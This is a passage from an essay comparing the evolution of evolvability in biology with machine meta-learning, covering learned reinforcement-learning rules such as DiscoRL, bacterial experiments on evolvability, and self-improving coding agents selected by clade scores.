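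On the right, ∇L*(θ′) is the direction in which the error rises fastest from the adapted weights. The bracket accounts for how the step depends on the starting point. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a direction unchanged, and ∇²L measures how the slope changes as the weights change. The equation therefore gives the outer loop a direction and a size for the change in every weight.

A network's starting weights are the point from which learning begins, like G, and they also determine how the network's output responds to each later adjustment, like B. Kounios and colleagues kept these two roles separate.

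A network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections, can bias learning much as a shared gene biases mutation. A convolutional network, used for images, applies the same small set of weights to every part of the picture. An adjustment that helps the network detect an edge in one corner therefore helps it detect that edge everywhere, just as one mutation can lengthen both legs. People designed this arrangement because they knew objects look much the same wherever they appear. An outer loop that searches through architectures could in principle find such regularities itself.

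### Learning the learning rule

Changing the learning rule goes further because it alters the inner step itself (S in the notation of the two loops). *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways* describes a version inspired by the brain. In each round, a new network learns by adjusting its connections according to a rule, and the outer loop then adjusts the rule.

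Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a complete rule that was learned in toy environments and also worked, to some extent, on Atari video games. Five years later a team at Google DeepMind published a much stronger system, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

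An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions and predicts something its designers have specified, usually future reward. A DiscoRL agent makes additional predictions that have no specified meaning (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). These predictions begin as arbitrary numbers, and the learning rule determines what they come to represent.

The rule is itself a neural network. It takes in a short stretch of an agent's experience: the agent's action probabilities and predictions at each moment, the rewards, and whether the game ended. It processes the stretch backwards, so that later events can affect the targets for earlier moments. It puts out a target for the action probabilities, π̂, and targets for two sets of predictions, ŷ and ẑ. The agent then adjusts its weights to reduce the gap between its outputs and the targets:

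Loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + auxiliary terms

Here π, y and z are the agent's own outputs, and D measures how far apart two outputs are.

At the start the rule has random weights, so it teaches agents nothing useful. To improve it, the researchers trained many agents at once on different games, all with the same rule. They then calculated how a small change to the rule would have changed the agents' weights, and how that would have changed their rewards. This is the meta-gradient:

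∇J(η) ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)]

The rule's weights are η, an agent's weights are θ, and J is the reward. As in MAML, the outer loop traces the effect of a change through the learning that follows it. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) adds that each agent lived for between 20 million and 200 million steps before being replaced. The agents' weights were discarded and only the rule was kept, so DiscoRL has the loops of matching A.

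The first version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. It took 128 agents and 1,024 of Google's specialised processor cores running for 64 hours, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game. It scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published human-designed rule. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

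The researchers had developed the rule on those same games, so the more informative test is whether it transfers to new environments. To test this, they froze the rule and used it to train agents from scratch, so any advantage had to come from how the agents learned. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a very complex dungeon game.

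A second version, Disco103, also trained on ProcGen and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on everything else. Its gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 could come from having trained on them, but it also reached human level on Crafter, a survival game that neither version had trained on. Training on a broader set of tasks seems to have produced a better general rule, although Disco103 also used twice as many processor cores.

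Under the rule, agents learned to make new kinds of predictions, which rose sharply before large rewards and carried information about how varied the agents' future actions would be. The rule also used later predictions as targets for earlier ones, a technique called bootstrapping that people had already invented. People still designed the agents' architecture, the form of the loss and the outer loop. The strongest results come from games with a fixed set of actions.

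Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested Disco103 with much smaller agents and only 4 million steps of training, compared with 200 million in DiscoRL's own tests. He compared it with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm, on six tasks. Disco103 scored higher on the Atari games Qbert (874 to 409) and Seaquest (441 to 389) and lower on the other four. The two sets of results are compatible, because a rule that performs best after long training need not do so after short training.

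Gaspard also trained a rule of his own on 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks. New agents trained with it did better on all six tasks than agents trained with the untrained version of the rule. But the untrained version did about as well as random play, and DQN beat the trained rule on every task. Gaspard suggests that his games may have been too narrow, or the training too short. Learned rules, like the circuits of Parter and colleagues, seem to carry over best when the new problems resemble the old ones.

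### Where the comparison breaks

In biology, mutations occur regardless of whether they would help. Development biases their effects, but the bias reflects what worked for ancestors. In the beak example with b at 1, every mutation to either gene keeps the halves matched, but half of these mutations shorten the beak when the bird needs a longer one. Development therefore keeps variation on the right line, where both halves change length together, without favoring the right direction along it. A meta-gradient gives both the line and the direction, because the outer loop calculates it from the results of the current rule.

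The difference between a mutation and a gradient step grows with the number of things that can vary. For 100 traits, the table B has 10,000 entries. If a mutation changed all of them at random, only about one hundredth of its size (1/√10,000) would typically lie along the most useful direction, whereas a gradient lies entirely along it. Bias narrows the gap by making most of the useless directions unreachable, which is why Parter and colleagues' circuits often needed only one or two mutations when the goal was of a familiar kind.

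Selection does extract a direction from random mutations. In Grimmer's equation, the average genotype of a population follows the gradient of log fitness, even though individual mutations do not. But the population gets this information only by producing many variants, most of which do worse. Meta-gradients are also demanding to compute, and Oh and colleagues needed several special techniques to make computing theirs practical. Still, each meta-gradient shows how to change every weight in the rule, while one mutant's success or failure shows only whether that mutant was better.

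Not all meta-learning methods propose changes in this informed way. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm with evolution strategies. These make many random changes to a rule's parameters, test each one and shift the parameters toward those that scored well. The individual changes are as uninformed as mutations. In this respect, the analogy with biology breaks down for some machine methods but not all, depending on how they propose changes.

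*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these ways directly. One evolves a "black-box" rule, usually a neural network that people can't easily interpret. Another uses a language model to propose new algorithms as code. The comparison also included distillation, according to *Alex Goldie receives 'Outstanding Paper for Scientific Understanding in Reinforcement Learning'*, an announcement from AIMS CDT, Goldie's doctoral centre at Oxford. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate a rule the search has already found.

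Goldie and colleagues judged each method by how well its algorithms did on the tasks used to find them and on new ones, how much experience and time the search took, and how easily people could understand the result. These criteria can conflict. People can read the code a language model writes, and a good proposal may save thousands of random trials, but the model can propose only what it can express in code. A neural rule can take forms that nobody would think to write down, but the search takes longer.

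Language models complicate the comparison with development. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs using language models, has produced new algorithms for games in which players can't see all the information. A language model that has learned from a lot of working code tends to propose code that runs. This resembles developmental bias, since most of the unworkable variants never appear. But such a system can also show the model the current program and its score, so that the next proposal, unlike a mutation, responds to the latest result.

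Informed proposals make each round more productive, but that alone doesn't make progress accelerate. DiscoRL improved its rule using a method that stayed the same throughout. For the rate of improvement to keep rising, the source of the proposals would have to improve too, as it might in agents that rewrite their own code.

### Do machines acquire modules?

Parter and colleagues measured how modular their circuits were. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible change, mutations in the changing world had slightly larger effects on the module where they occurred than mutations in the fixed world did (0.14 against 0.12), and much smaller effects on other modules (0.01 against 0.04).

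DiscoRL has one clear division, between the learning rule and the agent it trains. The same rule can train larger agents, or agents with different inputs and actions, because it works on their outputs rather than their internal connections. This division is as useful as any biological module, but people designed it, whereas biological modules evolved without a designer.

Meta-learning might still produce modules inside a network, since many training tasks share subproblems, as modularly varying goals do. But a lineage faces its goals one after another and may be rewired for each, while in meta-learning a single set of starting weights has to serve every task. The meta-learning case is closer to the one in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, where one genotype must produce several patterns.

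Modularity and evolvability may not require varied tasks. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved simulated networks with a penalty for every connection. These became significantly more modular and more evolvable than networks selected for performance alone. Parter and colleagues found that a preference for small circuits destroyed facilitated variation, but they penalised gates rather than connections. Saving gates encourages a circuit to use the same part for several jobs, while saving connections encourages it to keep its parts separate.

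Adding a penalty for connections to an outer objective might well have the same effect. But the evidence so far comes from small evolved networks, and a network that learns by gradients may become organised differently. Repeating Parter and colleagues' measurement would settle the question for a particular system, by changing the weights that matter most for one task and measuring how much performance on the others suffers.

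## Comparing what is selected: present success or future adaptability

Development and learning rules determine which variants appear, and selection determines which of them last. Natural selection favors the variants that leave the most offspring in the present. A programmer can instead select the variants that will adapt best later, although many don't.

### Why a future benefit doesn't help a gene now

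Suppose a population of bacteria contains equal numbers of two types. Type B leaves 1% fewer descendants per generation than type A, but only B's genome allows a very beneficial mutation, which takes 500 generations to appear. The ratio of B to A shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each generation, so after 500 generations it is 0.99^500, or about 0.007, and B makes up less than 1% of the population. B's potential to gain the mutation did not slow its decline, because selection works only through differences in survival and reproduction that have already happened.

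Whether the potential ever matters depends on population size. Among 10 million bacteria, about 65,000 would still be B, and any one of them could acquire the mutation and take over. Among 100 bacteria, the same ratio gives fewer than one B, so B has probably died out. Second-order selection requires a lineage to survive until the beneficial mutation occurs, and the gene that made the benefit possible to stay in the same genome as that mutation afterwards.

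### Hitchhiking and recombination

In asexual bacteria, a mutator stays with any beneficial mutation it causes. In sexual reproduction, recombination reshuffles genes and can soon separate the two, after which the beneficial mutation keeps spreading without the mutator. If they lie on different chromosomes, only half of the offspring that inherit the beneficial mutation also inherit the mutator. If carriers keep mating with non-carriers, only about one in a thousand copies of the beneficial mutation still shares a genome with the mutator after ten generations. Even if recombination separates the two genes in only 1% of offspring, the share falls to 37% after 100 generations.

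A DNA sequence that raises the mutation rate only within its own gene largely avoids this problem, because the sequence is close to the mutations it causes. It also avoids causing many harmful mutations in the rest of the genome.

A different restriction applies to robustness, the ability to tolerate mutations. A robust protein is more evolvable because it keeps working after mutations that would ruin a fragile one, and some of those mutations may lead towards a new function. Wagner explains that a mutation whose only benefit is robustness can spread only when N × μ is greater than 1, where N is the population size and μ is the rate of neutral mutations (those that neither help nor harm) per genome per generation. With N at 10,000 and μ at 0.00001, the product is 0.1, and the population contains so few mutations at any time that tolerating them makes almost no difference. Some viruses and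 microbes may exceed the threshold, but many eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals and plants, do not.

### Evolvability as a by-product

Selection can favor a mutation that improves future adaptability right away if the mutation also has an immediate benefit. In Wagner's experiment with fluorescent protein, some mutations that made the protein brighter also made it more robust, and this robustness accounted for more than 75% of what each contributed to later adaptation. Wagner therefore thinks the rise in evolvability was more than a by-product of brightness, although brightness helped cause it.

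Gene duplication could work in a similar way. Many enzymes weakly catalyse a second reaction. If that reaction becomes useful, extra copies of the gene help at once by making more of the enzyme. Later, one copy can mutate towards a new function while another keeps doing the old job. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave *E. coli* one or two copies of a fluorescent protein gene and selected for a new colour. Bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently evolve the colour faster. Often one copy decayed before it could acquire a new use.

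The bacterial SOS response is another candidate. When something damages a bacterium's DNA, the response switches on repair genes and raises the mutation rate, so it could help the lineage adapt as well as help the cell survive. *The SOS response increases bacterial fitness, but not evolvability* tested this by growing normal bacteria and a strain without a working response in a low dose of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The strain without the response began 8% less fit, but after 190 generations both had adapted and the gap had closed. The response therefore gave an immediate fitness benefit without speeding up adaptation.

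### Lynch's objection

The geneticist Michael Lynch made the best-known case against adaptive explanations of evolvability in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007). He argued that complexity, modularity and evolvability may be by-products of lower-level processes, including mutation and genetic drift. Drift is the change in gene frequencies that occurs when some individuals leave more offspring than others by chance. On this view, the fact that a trait helps a lineage evolve is not evidence that selection favored it for that reason.

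The objection is strongest for small populations. A gene whose advantage is smaller than roughly one divided by the population size spreads about as often as a gene with no advantage. In a population of 10,000, that threshold is 0.01%. A gene that helps only once in many generations can easily have a smaller average advantage than this. Animals and plants usually have much smaller populations than bacteria, so second-order selection should be weakest in the complex organisms people usually have in mind when they say evolution became better at evolving.

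One reply, from Wagner, is that some mutations raise both fitness and evolvability. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, add that selection can act on lineages as long as they differ in their potential to adapt and coexist long enough for the difference to show. This holds even if every mutation in them first spread for ordinary reasons.

Both replies show that evolvability can evolve adaptively, but Lynch's challenge is also about whether it did so in the history of life. This matters to the argument for acceleration because, if evolvability rose only as a by-product, evolution may still have become better at evolving, but there was no selection to keep the improvement going.

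### Eventual winners that started behind

Second-order selection occurred in the bacterium *E. coli* without anyone arranging it. Richard Lenski's laboratory had kept populations evolving for more than 50,000 generations, freezing samples along the way. Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four clones from generation 500 of one population (*Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, 2011). Two carried mutations that later spread through the whole population, so the researchers called them eventual winners. The other two, the eventual losers, belonged to lineages that died out.

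All four clones were fitter than their ancestor, but the eventual losers were fitter than the eventual winners. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the researchers estimated the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 generations without further mutations. The researchers then replayed evolution by growing ten populations from each clone for 883 generations. The winners' descendants almost always came out ahead.

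The mutation rates did not differ. The losers carried a mutation in *topA*, a gene that affects how tightly the cell's DNA is wound. This mutation helped them early on, but it prevented them from benefiting significantly from a later mutation in another gene, *spoT*, which greatly helped bacteria without the *topA* mutation.

Faster improvement by a less fit clone is not good evidence of evolvability by itself. Johnson, Martsul and colleagues (2019) note that fitter microbes tend to be less adaptable, partly because the same beneficial mutation adds less to a genotype that is already fit. This could explain why the strain without an SOS response improved more (a larger Aₖ − A₀) and caught up with normal bacteria. But the eventual winners both improved more than their rivals and overtook them in final fitness, Aₖ.

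The biologist Massimo Pigliucci told The New York Times (2011) that evolvability could explain why some animals come in many forms while their close relatives have barely changed, if it matters in competition from one generation to the next. The experiment shows that it can. However, the flasks held very large populations, which let the eventual winners survive while they were behind, and the environment was unnaturally constant. Michael Desai, a Harvard biologist who was not involved, told Akst that the question is how common such interactions between mutations are. The winners had also merely avoided one mutation that closed off a useful path, and did not have a mechanism for evolving that selection had built up step by step.

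### Selecting lineages in the laboratory

Barnett, Meister and Rainey tested whether selection on lineages could build such a mechanism. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has two useful forms in an unshaken vial of broth. One makes large amounts of cellulose and forms a mat at the surface. The other makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. The mat gives the non-producers somewhere to grow, and non-producers growing alone use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours mutants that can reach the surface.

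The researchers started a vial with a single mat-forming type, waited six days, spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of non-producers. They used one such colony to start the next vial, waited three days and looked for mat-formers. Then they repeated the cycle. Because each vial started from a single colony, the lineage had to produce the required form by a new mutation each time.

Each of the four metapopulations was a group of eight lineages. When a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. A lineage's survival therefore depended directly on its ability to produce useful mutations. Because the researchers imposed this rule, the experiment is closer to a programmer's outer loop than to most natural populations.

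The four metapopulations, labelled A to D, did not all find the same solution:

| Metapopulation | What evolved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A broken repair gene, *mutS*, with about 300 times the mutation rate across the genome | Descendants of one lineage took over |
| B | A sequence in one gene that mutates about 10,000 times faster than before, with no change in the general rate | Descendants of one lineage took over and lasted to transition 80 |
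| C | A broken repair gene, *uvrD*, with about 350 times the mutation rate across the genome | Descendants of one lineage took over |
| D | No lasting solution | All lineages died out at transition 48 |

A and C evolved ordinary mutators, but in B the mutations that switched the bacteria between forms became concentrated in one gene. Barnett and colleagues reconstructed B's history from more than 500 mutations. At first, the switches came from mutations in many different genes, but eventually *pflu0185* accounted for 59% of them. Its protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so the bacteria make no cellulose when the gene works and form mats when it fails.

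Most of the later switches in this gene came from gaining or losing copies of a seven-letter stretch of DNA, GGTGCCC. Cells read the letters of a gene in groups of three. One extra copy adds seven letters, which shifts all the later groups and disables the gene. Losing that copy restores the original reading. Gaining two more also restores the later groups, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences are prone to this kind of error because the two strands of DNA can slip and pair at the wrong repeat during copying. Each added copy makes further slips more likely.

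A lineage that inherited the first duplication was about five times as likely to survive the next transition as one that had switched through any other mutation. As these switches became common in B, the extinction rate per transition fell from 26% to 10%. With five extra copies, the most that arose in the main experiment, the rate of such mutations in the gene was more than 10,000 times the ancestral rate.

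The mechanism depended on earlier mutations. Before the winning lineage expanded, *pflu0185* and the DNA next to it had acquired 24 mutations, which selection on cells favored because each produced the form needed at the time. Some damaged the protein, and others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as the ancestor did. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to copying errors, so the duplication became more likely. Selection on lineages then kept the arrangements that switched well.

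Barnett and colleagues also tested whether harsher conditions would develop the mechanism further. They founded 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and required a switch every 24 hours. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and every one of these died out at the next one. Lineages that had gained copies survived. After ten transitions the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

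Fast switching had another benefit. Additional mutations accompanied 21% of the mat-to-non-producer transitions caused by the repeats, compared with 6% of the others. Some of these mutations improved growth, and two of them together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that lineages that switch early have more time to adapt to other features of the vial. Here greater evolvability sped up further adaptation, as premise 2 of the argument requires, though only within one experiment.

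The repeats switch the bacteria between only two forms, both of which their ancestors had produced many times. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) said the result looks like foresight, but it is a memory of past environments, like the genetic triggers that Parter, Kashtan and Alon found in circuits. Its benefit is also limited, because the number of extinctions can't fall below zero.

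Li and colleagues treat the experiment as proof that evolvability can evolve as a trait in its own right. It is strong evidence of that, because the researchers could follow the mechanism as it formed, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens in nature. Barnett and colleagues call their own procedure "contrived" and expect such strict selection on lineages to be uncommon. Their best natural parallel is bacteria that infect animals, where the immune system repeatedly kills most of the population and the survivors must produce new variants. Many of these bacteria have similar repeats in the genes that affect their contact with the host. The argument is much harder to extend to animals and plants, which have smaller populations and frequent recombination.

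### Direct selection for evolvability in neural networks

A programmer doesn't have to wait for lineages to die out. Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019), in *Evolvability ES*, measured what mutations did to a neural network and adjusted its weights to make the effects more varied. Their method starts from one central set of weights and makes thousands of randomly mutated copies. Let z be one of these copies and B(z) its behaviour, such as where a simulated robot finishes after walking for a fixed time. One version of the method maximises the variance:

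J = E[(B(z) − B̄)²]

B̄ is the average behaviour of the copies. The outer loop shifts the central weights in the direction that increases J, then makes new copies. A second version maximises entropy, which is highest when the behaviours are spread evenly. The earlier Evolvability Search had to test many offspring of every individual in a population. Evolvability ES needs no more tests than an ordinary evolution strategy, because it uses the same mutated copies to estimate which direction increases variety.

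In one experiment, a network of about 74,000 weights controlled a two-legged robot that could walk left or right. After training, about half of the small random mutations to the evolved weights produced a robot that walked left, and the rest produced one that walked right. As with the repeats in *Pseudomonas*, a mutation could easily produce either of two opposite behaviours, but here the programmers wrote that property into the objective.

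This reduced present performance somewhat. On average, the mutated copies walked 92% to 94% as far as those from a method that rewarded distance alone. With a four-legged robot, where the mutations produced walking in nearly every direction, the figure was 83% to 85%.

Gajewski and colleagues compared their method, Evolvability ES, with MAML. They gave each system a direction to walk in. For Evolvability ES they made 40 mutated copies and kept the best, and for MAML they took a learning step. The entropy version of Evolvability ES walked significantly further than MAML, and the variance version did about as well.

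Evolvable weights also helped when they were the starting point for an ordinary evolutionary search for walking in one direction. After 5, 10 and 20 generations, the robots walked further than robots that started from random weights. Random weights are a fairly weak baseline, since they can't walk at all. A network already trained to walk in another direction would have been a stronger one. The method also rewards variety, which is only useful when the designers measure the right kind of behaviour. Distance and direction were obvious choices for a walking robot, but there may be no equally obvious choice for a system that writes software.

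### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The issue becomes more practical with coding agents. A coding agent can be told to improve its own harness, which is the code around its language model. The model's weights usually stay fixed. Each edited version is a child that can have children of its own, so the versions form a family tree.

The designer has to choose which agent makes the next edit. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes SICA, which picks the best agent so far by benchmark score, speed and cost. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents DGM, which keeps an archive of all the agents it discovers but also judges them by their coding scores. Its rationale is that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself. If so, selecting for present success would be enough to improve future adaptability too, much as selecting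 for a brighter protein also produced a more evolvable one.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and proposed an alternative. They score an agent by its clade, the agent together with all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word for a group that shares a common ancestor. The estimate is simply the proportion of tests that the whole clade has passed:

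clade score = passes in the clade ÷ (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent P passes 6 of 10 tests and its children pass 15 of 30, while agent Q passes 5 of 10 and its children pass 21 of 30. P's own score is higher, 60% to 50%, but Q has the higher clade score, which combines an agent's results with its children's, at 65% (26 of 40) to 52.5% (21 of 40). The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, would therefore usually choose Q to produce the next child. The choice is partly random, especially among agents with few tests, so that one unlucky result doesn't end a promising line.

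The "Gödel" in the name comes from a theoretical machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will increase its long-term success. Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to reproduce that machine's decisions. A clade's true value is the expected performance of the best agent it will eventually contain. The proof assumes that tests can be repeated without affecting each other, that only the final agent's performance matters and that every edit uses the same amount of resources. HGM only estimates the true value, so the proof does not guarantee that it will make the same decisions.

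To see how well each method's score predicted later success, Wang and colleagues took the finished family trees and correlated each agent's score with the best result among its descendants. They used two coding benchmarks, Polyglot and a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The weighted correlations give more influence to agents with more tests.

| Method and what it scores | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
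|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: the agent itself | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM: the agent itself | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM: the agent's clade | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score was thus a weak predictor, accounting for between 8% and 20% of the variation for SICA and DGM (the squared correlations). The clade score did better, but without the weighting its lead on SWE-bench was small. It also had an advantage because it used tests of later agents. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant, to avoid predicting a result from itself, but other branches still supplied information that an agent's own score can't contain.

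The correlations may overstate how well present scores predict improvement. Suppose two agents score 40% and 50%, and their best descendants score 55% and 56%. The better agent has the better descendant, but its line improved by only 6 points, while the other improved by 15. Descendants inherit most of their ancestor's code, so a good agent tends to have good descendants even if its line hardly improves. The correlation with Aₖ can therefore be positive while the correlation with adaptability, Aₖ − A₀, is zero or negative, as it tends to be among microbes. HGM's clade score has the same weakness because it measures how many tests are passed rather than how much the line improves.

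HGM produced better agents than DGM and SICA. All three methods started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After up to 800 tests, SICA's best agent solved 50%, DGM's 53.3% and HGM's 56.7%. The gap between HGM and DGM is two tasks, and SICA kept running into errors after 360 tests. On Polyglot, where the starting agent solved 20.3%, SICA's best agent solved 25.4%, DGM's 27.1% and HGM's 30.5%. HGM also used less than half of DGM's computing time on SWE-bench, partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel.

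A longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent solved 40.1% of tasks from another benchmark, which it had not been tested on before, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor. So the edits improved coding beyond the tasks that guided the search.

### Machines that still select on present success

Other systems also use the clade score. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes one that does so because some useful edits don't raise benchmark scores immediately. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's way of choosing parents but changes how the agents make edits. An agent that fails a task can study how an agent from another lineage handled it and adapt the useful part to its own code. On Polyglot, this system raised one language model's score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing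 only the code around the model.

However, when a failed agent's child borrows an idea from another lineage, the child's successes raise the clade score of the failed agent's lineage and not that of the lineage that supplied the idea. Recombination has a similar effect when it separates a mutator from the mutation it caused. The designers could correct the clade scores by recording where each idea came from and sharing the credit, which natural selection cannot do.

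*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) observes that many self-improving agents still use task results to decide which agents to keep or develop. Some combine these results with statistics about lineages, but others, like SICA, go by the agent's own performance. One reason is that a present score is available as soon as an agent has taken its tests, whereas a score for adaptability also requires creating and testing its children. If each candidate needed ten children to be judged, and each child took as many tests as its parent, the number of tests would rise elevenfold. HGM reduces the extra testing by reusing tests it would run anyway, but a newly created agent still has no descendants to judge it by.

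Predicting the effect of an edit before making it could help with new agents. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a method that does this. The researchers judged the method by all the descendants it produced over 40 generations, including the failures, which is close to measuring the fraction of a lineage's mutations that are useful. In the median run, the average descendant solved 29.5% of ten test tasks, compared with 17% for HyperAgents, the system without prediction. But when HyperAgents revised every draft once, its figure rose to 29.25%, so prediction alone helped about as much as one revision. Using both raised the figure to 36.5%.

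Whether the analogy breaks down here therefore depends on how designers choose to select agents. HGM can return to an old agent after its grandchildren succeed, because the archive keeps every ancestor. Bacteria have no such archive, and the eventual winners in *E. coli* needed a huge population to survive until their advantage appeared. SICA has an archive but selects the agent with the best present score, so adaptability can improve only to the extent that it happens to correlate with coding performance. For systems like SICA, the biological doubts about premise 1 still apply.

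## Comparing the outer goal: written down or implied

Programmers wrote the scores that HGM and SICA use to select agents, whereas nobody wrote one for *E. coli*. People often say, for this reason, that meta-learning has an explicit objective and evolution doesn't. "Explicit" can mean that someone has stated the goal, that the goal stays fixed, or that the outer loop can compute it.

All three are true of the wave network. Finn, Abbeel and Levine wrote its goal as a formula that stayed the same throughout training, and in each round the program estimated the formula's value from a sample of waves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as the standard form of meta-learning, with one written loss for the inner loop and another for the outer loop.

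A goal can also have some of these properties without the others. HGM's designers defined an agent's true value exactly, but the program can only estimate it. Other goals are stated but not fixed. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents whose tasks or rewards change as the agents improve. Some programs write new tasks for an agent and match the difficulty to its recent success rate. The agent's score is easy to compute in any round, but scoring 50% in round 100 may take far more skill than scoring 50% in round 1.

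Nobody stated a goal for natural selection, and no step in it computes fitness. Birds eat some moths and the survivors lay eggs, whether or not a biologist counts them. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) calls a process intrinsic if the evolving system's own parts carry it out, and extrinsic if a programmer adds it from outside. Evaluation is intrinsic in natural selection and extrinsic in the wave network. It is harder to say whether evolution's goal stays fixed, because that depends on whether fitness is a goal at all.

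### Is fitness a goal or a measurement?

*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, argues that fitness is only a measurement. In its main example, a breeder has 100 moths and wants paler ones. One gene sets the colour, and 60% of its copies are the pale version. The breeder breeds all the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In the next generation, 67.5% of the copies are pale.

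If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, each pale copy in the original population leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5. These numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours one over the other. The breeder's goal was pale moths rather than fitness, and any trait the breeder chose would have had the higher fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly argues that four definitions of fitness each measure the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

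On this view, selection acts on traits, and the favoured traits keep changing. Some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote to it. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin kills their competitors, so selection favours it. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection disfavours it. When the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too. After the bacteria lose the antidote, the toxin is useful again.

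In a comment on the essay, leogao replies that reinforcement learning also has shifting targets. Early in training, the Go program AlphaGo may get rewards for a tactic that beats weak opponents, but later get none because its opponents have learned to defend against it. The essay's author answers that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria resemble a program that is rewarded first for winning and then for losing.

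This answer compares the bacteria's traits with AlphaGo's wins. A fairer comparison matches toxins with tactics, since both go in and out of favour, and descendants with wins, since both always count. leogao also points out that the order of cause and effect differs between breeding and nature. A breeder picks a colour and then decides which moths reproduce. In nineteenth-century England, soot first darkened the moths' surroundings, and dark moths then became common because birds overlooked them. Survival and reproduction explain why the favoured colour changed, but a list of favoured colours doesn't.

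Even so, natural selection doesn't always raise average fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch separates the claim that selection reliably raises a population's average fitness from the claim that each organism ends up doing the best it can, given what the others do. The first claim can fail even when selection is the only process at work. Suppose a bush among bushes leaves 10 seedlings, while a tree among bushes shades its neighbours and leaves 12. Among trees, a bush leaves 4 seedlings and a tree leaves 7. A tree always leaves more seedlings than a bush with the same neighbours, so trees take over, and the average falls from 10 seedlings to 7. Average fitness can also fall without such competition, because recombination may put a gene that helped a parent into a combination where it harms the offspring.

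The example is consistent with the second claim, since a tree growing among other trees would do worse as a bush. But Birch doubts that any such principle holds universally, and recommends finding the conditions under which one holds and then checking whether they applied when a particular trait evolved.

AlphaGo's average score has the same problem. When programs play each other, every win is another program's loss, so the average win rate stays at one half however strong they all become. Programmers can still measure progress by playing the latest version against an old one. Lenski's laboratory could do the same with *E. coli* because it had frozen samples, but natural selection has no such archive. In this case, machine learning and evolution differ less in whether the goal is fixed than in whether anyone can measure progress from outside the contest.

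Other writers defend fitness as the goal. *Are humans misaligned with evolution* holds that fitness is the single most correct measure of evolution's success. Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues' *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* treats fitness as a measure of performance and asks what properties that measure should have. The discussion in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* raises the difficulty that bacteria and trees make up more of life than humans do, so what evolution selects for may depend on how much each organism counts.

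For the argument about acceleration, though, this dispute changes little, because either way selection acts on present fitness and not on Aₖ.

### What a written goal makes possible

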